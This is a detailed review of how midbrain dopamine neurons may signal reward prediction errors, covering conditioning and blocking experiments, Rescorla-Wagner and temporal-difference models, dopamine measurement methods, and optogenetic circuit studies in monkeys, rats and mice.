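# Dopamine, reward prediction error and reinforcement learning in the brain

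## Reward, conditioning and how dopamine is measured

Dopamine is a neurotransmitter, a chemical that nerve cells release to act on other nerve cells. It takes part in movement, motivation and learning. Parkinson's disease follows the loss of dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain, addictive drugs raise dopamine levels, and animals will work for stimulation of the same cells. Since the late 1990s, most research on dopamine and learning has centred on the hypothesis that brief changes in the firing of these cells carry a reward prediction error, which is the reward an animal receives minus the reward it predicted. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed this in 1997, after recordings from monkeys turned out to resemble an error term that computer scientists already used in learning algorithms. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026)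 count this resemblance among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but also describe dopamine signals that the original hypothesis cannot explain. Both judgements rest on conditioning experiments and a few techniques for measuring dopamine, each of which misses something.

### Conditioning

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. Ivan Pavlov paired a neutral stimulus, such as the tick of a metronome, with food, and his dogs began to salivate at the stimulus alone. The stimulus is the cue (in older terms, the conditioned stimulus), the food is the outcome (the unconditioned stimulus), and the learned salivation is the conditioned response. The food arrives whatever the dog does, whereas in instrumental (or operant) conditioning the outcome depends on the animal's action. Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes and found that actions with pleasant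 results became more frequent and those with unpleasant results rarer. He called this the law of effect.

If the cue keeps appearing without the outcome, the conditioned response fades, which is called extinction. The response often returns after a rest, so extinction is not just forgetting. In second-order conditioning, a new stimulus precedes an established cue, and animals start responding to the new stimulus too, even though food never directly followed it.

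Behaviour is an imperfect measure of learning, because an animal may have learned something without yet showing it. Dudhabhate and Costa recount how Edward Tolman and others showed that animals exploring freely without reward learn associations that guide their behaviour later.

### Blocking

Psychologists at first assumed that a cue and an outcome needed only to occur close together for an animal to connect them. Leon Kamin's experiments at McMaster University made that assumption very hard to keep. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, trained hungry rats to press a bar for food and then, while they pressed, presented a three-minute cue that ended in a half-second electric shock. A rat that fears the cue stops pressing. He measured the fear with a suppression ratio,

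B / (A + B),

where B is the number of presses during the cue and A the number in the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means that the cue changed nothing; a ratio of 0 means that the rat stopped pressing altogether.

The control rats received eight pairings of a compound cue, noise and light together, with shock. When the light then came on alone, they almost stopped pressing, with a median ratio of 0.05. Another group first received sixteen pairings of the noise alone with shock, then the same eight compound pairings. Their ratio to the light was 0.45. Rats that had received 24 pairings of noise with shock, and never the light, had a ratio of 0.44. The earlier training with the noise had blocked learning about the light, even though the light had been paired with shock as often as in the control rats.

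The blocked rats noticed the light, at least on the first compound trial, although Kamin had first suspected otherwise. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 when the light was first added to the noise, before any rat could know how the trial would end. When Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes at the moment he added the light, the rats learned to fear the light (0.14). The strength of the shock could not explain this, because rats that received the stronger shock from the beginning remained largely blocked (0.36). Kamin concluded that an outcome produces learning only if it surprises the animal. Another test supported this conclusion. Blocked rats later learned about the light slightly faster than rats new to it, and they gained as much of this advantage from one compound trial as from eight, consistent with the fact that the shock could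 have been surprising only on the first.

Rescorla, in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment. When he made shocks equally probable with and without a tone, the animals did not come to fear the tone. When he confined shocks of the same probability to the tone, they did. Shocks accompanied the tone in both cases, but the tone carried information about them only in the second.

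Kamin used shock as the outcome, but blocking also occurs with food. Boddez, Haesen and colleagues (2014), in *Selectivity in associative learning*, list demonstrations in snails, honeybees, goldfish, rats and people. However, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*, failed to find blocking in fifteen experiments with rats and mice. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, objects that in ten of these experiments both cues were sounds, which animals may confuse, and that in three others the control animals hardly responded to the test cue, so blocking could not be detected. Maes's team had excluded those three in a reanalysis and still found no effect. Blocking therefore seems to depend on the choice of stimuli more than textbooks suggest. Rescorla's result is still independent evidence against the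 old assumption.

The cause of blocking, when it does occur, is harder to establish. One possibility is that learning depends on surprise. Animals might instead stop attending to a redundant cue, or learn about it normally and then discount it at the test because the other cue is a better predictor. People may also reason their way to the answer. Boddez and colleagues cite experiments in which blocking grew stronger after people learned that the effects of two causes add up, and weaker when a second task occupied their working memory. Some of the best evidence for surprise comes from crickets. *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* reports that a first round of pairing under a drug that blocks dopamine receptors prevented learning in a later round with the same cue. The experiments used only one cue, so competition between cues could not explain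 the result. They do not show whether the same holds in mammals.

### What "reward" means

Researchers use the word "reward" in more than one sense. In a behavioural experiment, a reward is an outcome that an animal will work for, such as sugar water for a thirsty mouse. In a learning algorithm, it is a number that scores an outcome. To model a monkey drinking juice, a researcher has to choose a number for the juice, and the last drop may deserve a smaller number than the first. In the algorithm, the value of a situation is the expected sum of the future rewards that follow from it, with later rewards counted for less.

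An event reinforces an action if the animal afterwards performs the action more often. Both food and the end of a shock can do this. Pleasure is a feeling, which researchers infer in animals from facial reactions, and it need not occur together with reinforcement. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that electrical stimulation of certain brain regions reinforced behaviour in rats, but the experiment did not show whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) traces the idea that dopamine neurons contribute to learning back to this discovery.

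### The dopamine system

The midbrain dopamine neurons lie in two adjoining regions, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area (VTA). According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, substantia nigra cells send fibres to the dorsal (upper) striatum, and VTA cells send theirs mainly to the ventral striatum, also called the nucleus accumbens. Other fibres reach the cortex, including the prefrontal cortex. The striatum is the input structure of the basal ganglia, a set of deep nuclei that help to select actions. Dopamine alters how striatal cells respond to excitatory signals from the cortex.

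Most of the striatum's output cells are one of two kinds, named after the dopamine receptor they carry. Dopamine raises the level of cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule inside the cell, when it acts on D1 receptors and lowers it when it acts on D2 receptors, as *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation* explains. D1 neurons begin the direct pathway through the basal ganglia, which on the standard account promotes movement, while D2 neurons begin the indirect pathway, which restrains it. Dopamine also changes the strength of the connections onto both kinds of cell, which could leave a lasting trace of a reward.

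Dopamine neurons in the VTA are mixed with other types of cell. Roughly 20–40% of VTA cells release GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, according to *Neural circuits provide insights into reward and aversion*. Researchers who record from the region with an electrode therefore have to work out which type of cell they are recording.

### Measuring dopamine

Phasic changes in dopamine last from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, while the tonic (background) level drifts slowly. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) note in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* that dopamine neurons fire faster for only about 200 milliseconds after a reward that is better than expected. Some measurement methods are far too slow to capture such a brief change.

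| Method | What it detects | Time resolution | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode recording, cells classed by waveform | Electrical spikes of single neurons | About a millisecond | Cell type is a guess; release stays unmeasured |
| Optogenetic identification | Spikes of genetically labelled neurons | About a millisecond | Few cells per animal; release stays unmeasured |
| Microdialysis | Dopamine in fluid drawn through a probe | Minutes | Brief bursts vanish in the average |
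| Fast-scan cyclic voltammetry | Current from dopamine at a carbon fibre | About a tenth of a second | One site at a time; poor for steady levels |
| Fibre photometry with dopamine sensors | Light from a modified receptor that binds dopamine | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Pools many nerve fibres; gives relative change |
| Functional MRI | Blood oxygen | Seconds | Not specific to dopamine |
| PET | A radioactive tracer that binds dopamine receptors | Tens of minutes | Too slow for single events |

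The field's founding data came from electrode recordings. Without a genetic label, experimenters classed a cell as dopaminergic if it fired slowly and its spikes were broad. Optogenetic identification tests cell type directly instead of inferring it from these features. Experimenters use genetic tools to make only the dopamine neurons produce channelrhodopsin, a protein that makes a cell fire when blue light strikes it, and they accept a cell as dopaminergic if it fires promptly after each flash. The method yields few identified cells per animal. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* reports recording 176 VTA neurons from mice and identifying 72 as dopaminergic, about five per animal.

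Microdialysis measures dopamine itself. Fluid flows through a thin probe with a porous membrane, dopamine seeps in from the surrounding tissue, and a chemical assay measures the amount. A ten-minute sample lasts three thousand times as long as the burst Kim and colleagues describe, so the method suits slow changes, such as the effect of a drug. Voltammetry is much faster. Experimenters sweep the voltage on a carbon fibre up and down, usually ten times a second, and dopamine at the tip loses electrons at a characteristic voltage, producing a current. The fibre also produces a large background current, and subtracting it removes the signal from any steady level of dopamine. Voltammetry has also proved difficult in some brain regions, including the dorsolateral striatum.

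Fluorescent sensors have largely changed which dopamine measurements are practical. *Ultrafast neuronal imaging of dopamine dynamics with designed genetically encoded sensors* (Patriarchi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) describes dLight1, a sensor made by replacing one loop of the human D1 receptor with a fluorescent protein. When dopamine binds, the receptor changes shape and the protein brightens. In slices of mouse striatum, dLight1 reached half its full response about 10 milliseconds after an electrical pulse, and the light faded over roughly 400 milliseconds. The sensor was about 70 times less sensitive to noradrenaline, a close chemical relative, than to dopamine. In a living mouse, an optical fibre, typically a fraction of a millimetre wide, carries the light out of the brain, and experimenters can record from the same animal for weeks.

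The methods agree only in part. *Distinct sub-second dopamine signaling in dorsolateral striatum* reports comparable results from dLight and voltammetry used simultaneously on the same brain slices, except after cocaine and other drugs that slow the removal of dopamine. Patriarchi and colleagues estimated that one pulse released 10–30 micromolar dopamine in the dorsal striatum, ten to a hundred times what voltammetry had indicated in the ventral striatum, though the different regions may explain some of the gap. *Dopamine encodes real-time reward availability and transitions between reward availability states* describes a task in which, at the start of an 80-second cue, the sensor detected a quick dip in dopamine that neither voltammetry nor a calcium signal had shown.

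Most of the methods used to measure dopamine directly in animals can't be used in healthy people. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises with many kinds of neural activity, so a response in the striatum may reflect signals from the cortex more than dopamine. PET is a more direct measure because dopamine competes with a radioactive tracer for its receptors, so less tracer binding suggests more dopamine. But a PET scan takes too long to separate the response to a cue from the response to a reward seconds later.

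### How the methods shaped the debate

*Memory-specific encoding activities of the ventral tegmental area dopamine and GABA neurons* supports the waveform rule, since optogenetically identified dopamine neurons had broader spikes and fired more slowly than identified GABA neurons. But the rule excludes atypical dopamine neurons before anyone has studied what they do. Classifying cells by their task responses is riskier, because if cells qualify by responding to reward in the expected way, the sample will tend to confirm the expectation. *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales* identified 15 of its 28 VTA neurons optogenetically and classed the other 13 as probably dopaminergic from their task responses. Even in the classic monkey recordings, only 55–80% of the dopamine neurons fitted the prediction-error pattern, according to Dudhabhate and Costa. Later work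 traced part of this diversity to the different brain regions that dopamine neurons supply.

In an animal that has practised a task for weeks, the cue reliably predicts the reward and the prediction-error signal is clear. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, argues in The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* that most tests of the theory used such animals, and that animals learning from scratch do not always follow its predictions. Sensors now allow researchers to measure dopamine during this early learning. When Patriarchi and colleagues followed mice from their first session with a cue and sugar water, the dopamine response to the cue began small and grew, while the response to the sugar water shrank, as the prediction-error account requires. The decline also fits Dudman's proposal that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns, so researchers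 can look for finer differences between the theories in the early sessions.

Electrodes and sensors also measure different things. An electrode in the midbrain records spikes near the cell body, while a sensor in the striatum detects dopamine released at the far end of the fibre, where local conditions affect how much is released. In the slices that Patriarchi and colleagues studied, a drug that blocks nicotinic receptors for acetylcholine, another transmitter, reduced the dopamine signal evoked by a single pulse to a little over half its former size. Acetylcholine in the striatum comes largely from local cells, so the striatum may adjust its own dopamine supply. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* describes a related proposal that midbrain firing carries the prediction error and local release in the striatum carries a separate signal for motivation. Testing this requires measuring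 both firing and release in the same task.

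## Reward prediction error

The prediction error is the reward received minus the reward predicted, but this definition does not specify how the animal forms the prediction or how far ahead it predicts. In the dopamine hypothesis, temporal-difference (TD) learning specifies both. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed TD learning in the 1980s from an older rule in animal psychology.

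### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that, on each trial, the strength V of the association between a cue and an outcome changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

Here λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support (zero if no outcome occurs), ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 for the salience of the cue and of the outcome. The term in brackets is the prediction error. All the cues on a trial share this error, so if a noise already fully predicts a shock, the error is zero and a light added to the noise gains no strength, which is Kamin's blocking effect.

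For a single cue followed by a reward of size r, the rule reduces to

V ← V + α(r − V),

where α is now the learning rate, the fraction of the error by which the prediction changes. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction moves halfway towards each new reward. After many trials it is a weighted average of past rewards, in which the latest reward has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25, the one before that 0.125, and so on. A lower learning rate spreads the weight over a longer history.

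Dudhabhate and Costa list several weaknesses of the rule. Associative strength had no clear meaning apart from its connection with behaviour. The rule also fails to explain latent inhibition, in which animals learn more slowly about a cue they have already met without any outcome. Above all, it treats a trial as a single event and ignores the timing within it. This causes a problem in second-order conditioning, where a new stimulus is paired with a cue that already predicts food. No food follows, so λ is zero and the error is negative. The rule therefore implies that the new stimulus should gain negative associative strength, but animals start responding to it.

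### Temporal-difference learning

TD learning divides the trial into moments and estimates the value of each. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, define the value at time t as

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …],

where E denotes the expected value and the sum runs to the end of the trial. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 per second, a reward of 1 that is ten seconds away contributes only about 0.35.

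To check such an estimate directly, the animal would have to wait for every reward in the trial and remember which predictions to correct. The definition offers a shortcut, because correct values must agree with each other from one moment to the next:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γV(t+1)].

The TD error is the amount by which the learner's estimates break this rule at a given step:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t).

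The learner then adjusts its estimate for the moment it has just left:

V(t) ← V(t) + αδ(t).

Under this rule, an error can occur at any time in the trial, even when no reward arrives. Without discounting, a cue that raises the expected future reward from 0 to 1 produces the same error as an unexpected reward of 1. The error at that cue can then update the prediction made at an earlier cue, which explains second-order conditioning.

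The learner also needs a way to tell one moment from another. Schultz and colleagues used a complete serial compound, which gives each time step after a cue its own signal and its own adjustable weight. This lets a light predict juice at a precise delay. They chose this representation for simplicity and acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus through time. They also assumed that future events depend only on the cues present now.

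### A worked example

Suppose each trial moves from a cue state to a delay state and ends with a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and all values start at zero. The cue appears at unpredictable times, so the value just before the cue stays at zero.

| Trial | Value of cue at start | Value of delay at start | Error when cue appears | Error when delay begins | Error at reward |
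|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.688 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.969 | 0.813 | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

On the first trial, the only error occurs at the reward, and half of it is added to the value of the delay state. On the second trial, the delay state is worth 0.5 and the cue state 0, so moving from the cue to the delay produces an error of 0.5, half of which is added to the value of the cue state. From the third trial onwards, the appearance of the cue also produces an error. With learning, the error moves to the earliest event that signals the reward, but the three errors in each row still add up to 1, apart from rounding.

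If the reward did not arrive on the sixth trial, the error at the expected time would be 0 − 0.969, or about −0.97. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the value of the cue would settle at 0.9 instead of 1.

### The recordings from monkeys

By 1997, Schultz's group had recorded single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys for more than a decade, and Dayan and Montague had been working on temporal-difference (TD) models of dopamine. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) had applied the theory to the recordings and used it to predict how people would choose in a simple card task. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) brought the data and the theory together for a wide readership.

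In one of the tasks, a monkey learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light appeared and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and received no juice, firing fell below its normal rate when the juice would have come. That was more than a second after the light, with no other stimulus in between, so the dip must have depended on some internal record of time. These results match what we would expect from the worked example.

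The neurons responded similarly to juice in the mouth and to the touch of a piece of apple, so the signal resembled a single number more than a description of the reward. The range of 55–80% for neurons that fitted the pattern appears to apply to each response separately, so the share that showed all the responses could be lower.

The experimenters ran a finer test by changing the timing of a fully predicted drop of juice. When the juice came half a second early or late, the neurons responded to it again, but firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. The late result follows directly from the TD equation, but the early result is harder for the simplest form of the model to explain. The weights attached to the later time steps still predict juice, so they should produce a dip at the usual time in that case too. The animal evidently stops expecting the juice once it has had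 it, so the model needs some way to cancel the prediction.

Schultz and colleagues also derived predictions for sequences of cues. If one light reliably precedes another and then juice, a trained monkey's dopamine neurons should respond only to the first light, and their activity should dip if the second does not appear at its usual time. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a later, more detailed test that used a task with several steps. The chance of reward rose towards the end of the sequence, so the discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle, and the responses of monkey dopamine neurons closely followed the TD error calculated for each step. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has no counterpart to these errors within a trial.

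### Quantitative tests

The shift of the dopamine burst from reward to cue, and the dip when an expected reward is missing, show only that firing changes in the right direction. *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal* (Bayer and Glimcher, 2005) tested which function of past rewards best predicts how strongly the neurons fire. Monkeys had to look from a central light to a target at the right time, with no signal for when that was. The earliest rewarded interval earned 0.2 millilitres of water, and each of four later intervals earned 0.02 millilitres more. About every 100 trials, the rewarded period shifted without warning, so the monkeys experienced runs of large, small and missing rewards.

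Across 50 neurons, firing after the reward matched the current reward minus a weighted average of recent rewards, as the simple learning rule above requires. This match held only when the outcome was better than expected. A reward that followed several failures could raise firing to five or six times its baseline, while the same reward in the middle of a long run of successes had little effect.

Two details limit what the experiment can establish. Bayer and Glimcher identified dopamine cells partly by their response to unpredicted water, a criterion that favours the theory. And the tone that began each trial evoked a burst that did not vary with the size of the coming reward. They attributed this to the uncertain timing in their task, but it means their evidence concerns the error at the reward much more than the TD error at a cue. The monkeys' next choices also depended only weakly on the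 size of the last reward, so the signal continued in well-practised animals even when it had little influence on their behaviour.

Ten years later, Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015), in *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, tested whether dopamine neurons subtract. Many neurons elsewhere in the brain appear to divide, scaling their response down by a fixed proportion. The two operations are hard to tell apart with only one reward size, so the researchers gave mice water drops of seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. On about half the trials, the water came without warning. On most of the others, an odour signalled when the water would come but not how much.

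Division would reduce large responses more than small ones, while subtraction would reduce them all by the same amount. The odour reduced the response by roughly the same amount at every reward size, and subtraction described 35 of 40 individual neurons better than division did. The researchers had identified these neurons optogenetically rather than by their response to reward.

The theory also needs support from measurements of dopamine release in the striatum. Hart and colleagues (2014) used voltammetry in the core of the nucleus accumbens while rats made choices with uncertain rewards. *The causal role between phasic midbrain dopamine signals and learning* reports that dopamine concentrations changed with the degree of uncertainty much as learning models and recordings of VTA neurons had predicted.

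All these tests also depend on the value assigned to the reward, r. The experiments above used the volume of liquid, but how much an animal values the same volume may differ from one trial to the next. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained monkeys to bid for juice under rules that made it best to bid exactly what the juice was worth to them. Bids for the same amount of juice varied, and the dopamine responses varied with them. For the equation to fit the neurons, therefore, r has to be the reward's value to the animal at that moment.

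### Can a slow neuron signal disappointment?

Dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that their firing rate cannot fall very far. The baseline in Bayer and Glimcher's monkeys averaged 5.3 spikes per second, so a negative error could lower the average rate by no more than that, while a large positive error could raise it by more than 20 spikes per second. In the 150-millisecond window they used to measure responses to unpredicted water, a resting neuron fires about 0.8 spikes on average. A pause in a single neuron on a single trial is therefore almost impossible to detect. In their data, the average firing rate after the reward did not reflect the size of negative errors.

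They suggested that a separate system might carry the negative errors. But they averaged firing over a fixed interval, which would miss any information in how long a pause lasts. The brain could also combine signals from many neurons, which would make small dips easier to detect. In rats, *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* found significant changes for positive errors in 13 of 44 neurons and for negative errors in 7, although the population as a whole shifted in the expected direction for both. Negative errors therefore seem to affect firing, but their effect is harder to detect.

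The asymmetry can also mislead researchers who average over trials. Suppose a reward arrives half the time, so the errors are +0.5 and −0.5 and average zero. If firing shows negative errors at only a fifth of their size, the average of +0.5 and −0.1 is +0.2, and the neuron appears to respond to a reward that the animal predicted as well as it could. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) showed in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* that the same thing happens throughout the delay between cue and reward, as errors from recent trials move back towards the cue. The averaged firing then climbs gradually towards the time of the reward, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Another group had observed such a climb and interpreted it as a signal of uncertainty, but on Niv and colleagues' account the average can show a climb even if no single trial contains one.

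### How a circuit could compute the error

To produce a TD error, a circuit has to combine a measure of the reward with the change in predicted value and send the result to wherever the brain stores its predictions. Watabe-Uchida, Eshel and Uchida (2017) conclude in *Neural circuitry of reward prediction error*, a review of anatomy, recordings and models, that dopamine neurons calculate the error themselves from several inputs rather than relaying a result calculated in another region.

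The inhibitory GABA neurons of the VTA provide one of these inputs. Their firing rises after a cue and stays high until the expected reward, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* notes that delivering or omitting the reward has little effect on it. Their firing therefore approximates the predicted reward. When Eshel and colleagues used light to raise these neurons' firing by about 10 spikes per second, nearby dopamine neurons responded less to unexpected water, and again the effect was subtractive. In other mice, they silenced the GABA neurons for one second around the outcome. Dopamine neurons then responded more strongly to a reward that an odour had predicted with 90% probability, as if the mouse had expected it less. The response recovered only partly, so other inputs probably contribute to the subtraction.

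The researchers also stimulated the GABA neurons on both sides of the brain after one of two odours that predicted the same small reward. The mice came to lick less after that odour, even on occasional trials without stimulation. The stimulation caused dips in dopamine, and the mice may have learned a lower value for the odour from these dips. If so, small dips are enough to produce learning.

The GABA neurons can explain why an expected reward evokes little dopamine. A burst at the cue also requires comparing the current value with the value a moment earlier. Experiments in which researchers teleported mice along a virtual corridor support the idea that dopamine follows this difference, but they do not show where the brain calculates it.

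### A temporal difference between striatum and midbrain

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for this comparison in the connections between the striatum and the midbrain. A natural reward changes activity throughout the brain, so they replaced it with optogenetic stimulation of dopamine axons in the lateral nucleus accumbens on one side. They adjusted the light until it released about as much dopamine as an 8-microlitre drop of water. The stimulation followed one odour on 75% of its trials, and nothing followed a second odour.

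Over days of training, the odour began to evoke dopamine, the response to expected stimulation shrank, and dopamine dipped when the stimulation did not come. Although an earlier report had not found this pattern, recordings from individual dopamine neurons that supply the same region confirmed it. However, the dip and the response to the odour were each only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water.

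In the striatum, the D1 neurons responded more and more strongly to the odour, while the D2 neurons' responses did not change. The D1 neurons did not respond to the dopamine itself. Their activity therefore resembled a value signal, which reflects a coming reward but not its arrival.

Next, the researchers used light to stimulate D1 neurons directly in untrained mice, treating the light as an artificial value signal. They used seven patterns of stimulation, and the TD equation makes a distinct prediction for each.

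| Stimulation of D1 neurons | Dopamine response that TD learning predicts |
|---|---|
| 1 second at 20 pulses per second | Burst at the start, dip at the end |
| 2 seconds at 20 pulses per second | The same, with the dip a second later |
| Ramp up from 0 to 40 pulses per second | Small rise, then a large dip when the light stops |
| Ramp down from 40 to 0 pulses per second | Large burst at the start, then a long suppression |
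| 3 seconds at 5, 10 or 20 pulses per second (three patterns) | Larger bursts and dips at higher rates; in between, a level below baseline if γ is less than 1 |

The D1 neurons' activity followed the light, and dopamine showed all of these features. The initial burst was surprising because D1 neurons are inhibitory and some connect directly to the VTA.

A two-phase filter described the relationship between D1 activity and the dopamine response well, and more complicated filters did no better. At each moment, the dopamine response was approximately a weighted sum of recent D1 activity, with positive weights for the newest activity and negative weights for activity slightly before it. The filter therefore subtracts slightly earlier activity from the newest activity. Fitted to part of the data, it explained 81% of the variation in dopamine release in the rest, and 69% of the variation in the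 firing of dopamine neurons.

When time is continuous and no reward is arriving, the TD error becomes

δ(t) = dV/dt + (ln γ)V(t).

The first term is the rate at which value is changing. If γ is 1, its logarithm is zero, and dopamine should respond only to changes in value. If γ is less than 1, the logarithm is negative, so a constant value should hold dopamine below its baseline. Dopamine was below baseline during the three-second patterns, and further below it at higher stimulation rates. Campbell and colleagues used the size of this effect to estimate a discount factor of 0.53 per second for the dopamine neurons. Estimates from earlier studies of mice were 0.56 and about 0.9. Individual dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount.

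A discount factor of 0.53 per second is steep, leaving a reward two seconds away with 28% of its value and one ten seconds away with less than 0.2%. The researchers propose that the balance between the filter's positive and negative phases sets the discount factor, and perhaps an animal's patience. They did not test whether altering this balance makes a mouse wait longer, so the link to behaviour remains a hypothesis.

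In a further experiment with real water, researchers silenced the lateral accumbens with the drug muscimol. Dopamine neurons then responded less to the odour that predicted water and much more to the water that followed it. Their responses to unpredicted water and to new odours did not change. This is what should happen if the accumbens normally supplies the prediction.

The recordings show that the subtraction happens somewhere between the firing of the D1 neurons and that of the dopamine neurons, but not which cells perform it. Fatigue in the dopamine neurons cannot easily explain the dip after the upward ramp, because the ramp had hardly made them fire. A synapse that weakens with use could produce a response to change, but could not by itself push dopamine below baseline during steady stimulation. Campbell and colleagues therefore favour a circuit with two routes. In one, D1 neurons may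 cause the burst by inhibiting cells that themselves inhibit the dopamine neurons. The other, whose net effect is inhibitory, would produce the delayed suppression.

The small response to the odour is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that this loop is sufficient for TD learning. The stimulation came 1.5 seconds after the start of the odour on three-quarters of trials. With the study's discount factor, a fully learned prediction should have produced a response roughly 29% the size of the stimulation, nearly six times what the researchers observed. They suggest that stimulation in one small area was too weak, or that natural rewards involve some other factor. If the second explanation is right, the loop performs the TD calculation but needs that factor to learn at normal strength.

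Other researchers have reservations too. In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Kauê Costa points out that the conditioning changed the animals' facial movements, and that a change in their choices would be stronger evidence that this is the minimum circuit for the TD error. Other regions could have taken part because the mice were awake, and he doubts how far the findings apply to natural settings. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton University regards the study as support for the prediction-error model, but notes that it remains unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth. In June 2026 Mesa described the data as unpublished, and in July the laboratory's website still listed the work by Campbell and colleagues only as a preprint.

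Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that the study shows which neurons take part in the calculation, but he does not accept that it settles which theory of learning is correct. In his rival model, dopamine neurons signal whether a meaningful event is causally related to a recent one. That calculation also involves a difference in value between the present state and the previous one, so a circuit that subtracts the past from the present could fit either theory.

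## Tests of whether dopamine causes learning

Recordings can show that dopamine neurons encode a prediction error, but not that the brain learns from it. A burst of dopamine might only help the animal move towards food while some other signal changes the synapses. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a 2017 review, describes the evidence as largely, if not entirely, correlative until very recently.

Dopamine is sufficient for learning if adding it produces learning that would not otherwise happen, and necessary if removing it prevents learning that would. The argument that dopamine drives TD learning in the brain requires it to be both. It also requires the dopamine response to a cue to drive learning in the same way as the response to a reward.

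| Premise | Kind of claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Firing follows the error even when a cue and a reward occur together but the animal learns nothing | Correlation | Record during blocking |
| A burst added to a predicted reward produces learning | Sufficiency | Stimulate during blocking |
| A pause added to a predicted reward makes a cue lose value | Sufficiency | Inhibit briefly while the expected reward arrives |
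| Without the burst, a surprising reward teaches nothing | Necessity | Inhibit during a surprising reward |
| The burst at a cue is also an error | Needed for TD learning | Inhibit at the cue |

Recordings from monkeys support the first premise. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) note in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* that presumed dopamine neurons hardly respond to the reward in a blocking procedure. Testing the other premises requires an experimenter to change dopamine activity.

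### Drugs and lesions

Researchers first tested whether dopamine causes learning by blocking dopamine receptors with drugs or destroying dopamine neurons with lesions. According to *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, both methods disrupted the reinforcing effect of electrical brain stimulation. But a rat that stops pressing a lever may have failed to learn, or it may know what the lever does and lack the energy or inclination to press it. Mice engineered to have no dopamine are an extreme case of this problem because they hardly move or eat without treatment.

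Researchers can give the drug during training and test the animal after it has worn off, so that a poor result cannot come from a direct effect of the drug on movement at the test. However, the drugged animal may have moved less, earned fewer rewards or paid less attention during training, and so had less to learn from. Most drugs also act for far longer than a prediction error lasts, so they change the tonic level of dopamine along with every burst and dip. A lesion made before training has the further drawback that it is still present at the test, when it can affect movement directly.

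Genetic changes that weaken the bursts are more selective, but they too last throughout the experiment, and their results are also mixed. In one study that Steinberg and colleagues cite, mice released less dopamine during Pavlovian conditioning but still developed conditioned approach.

### Adding a burst

Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics to add a burst of dopamine neuron activity at a chosen moment. They first taught rats that a sound meant sugar water was available at a port. During each 30-second sound, a rat that put its head in the port received sugar water for three seconds, up to six times. After 14 or 15 sessions, the experimenters added a flashing light to the sound for four days. The sound already predicted the sugar, so the rats should have learned little about the light. A preliminary experiment without stimulation confirmed this, as the rats later responded less to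 the light than rats that had seen it paired with an unfamiliar sound.

In the main experiment, three groups totaling 28 rats went through the same blocking procedure. In one group, each time sugar was delivered with the combined cue, a one-second train of 20 light pulses activated dopamine neurons in the VTA. A control group received the same pulses but lacked the light-sensitive protein. Another had the protein but received the pulses between trials. The next day, all the rats saw the flashing light alone, without sugar or stimulation. When it first appeared, the rats that had received stimulation with the sugar spent more time in the port than either control group.

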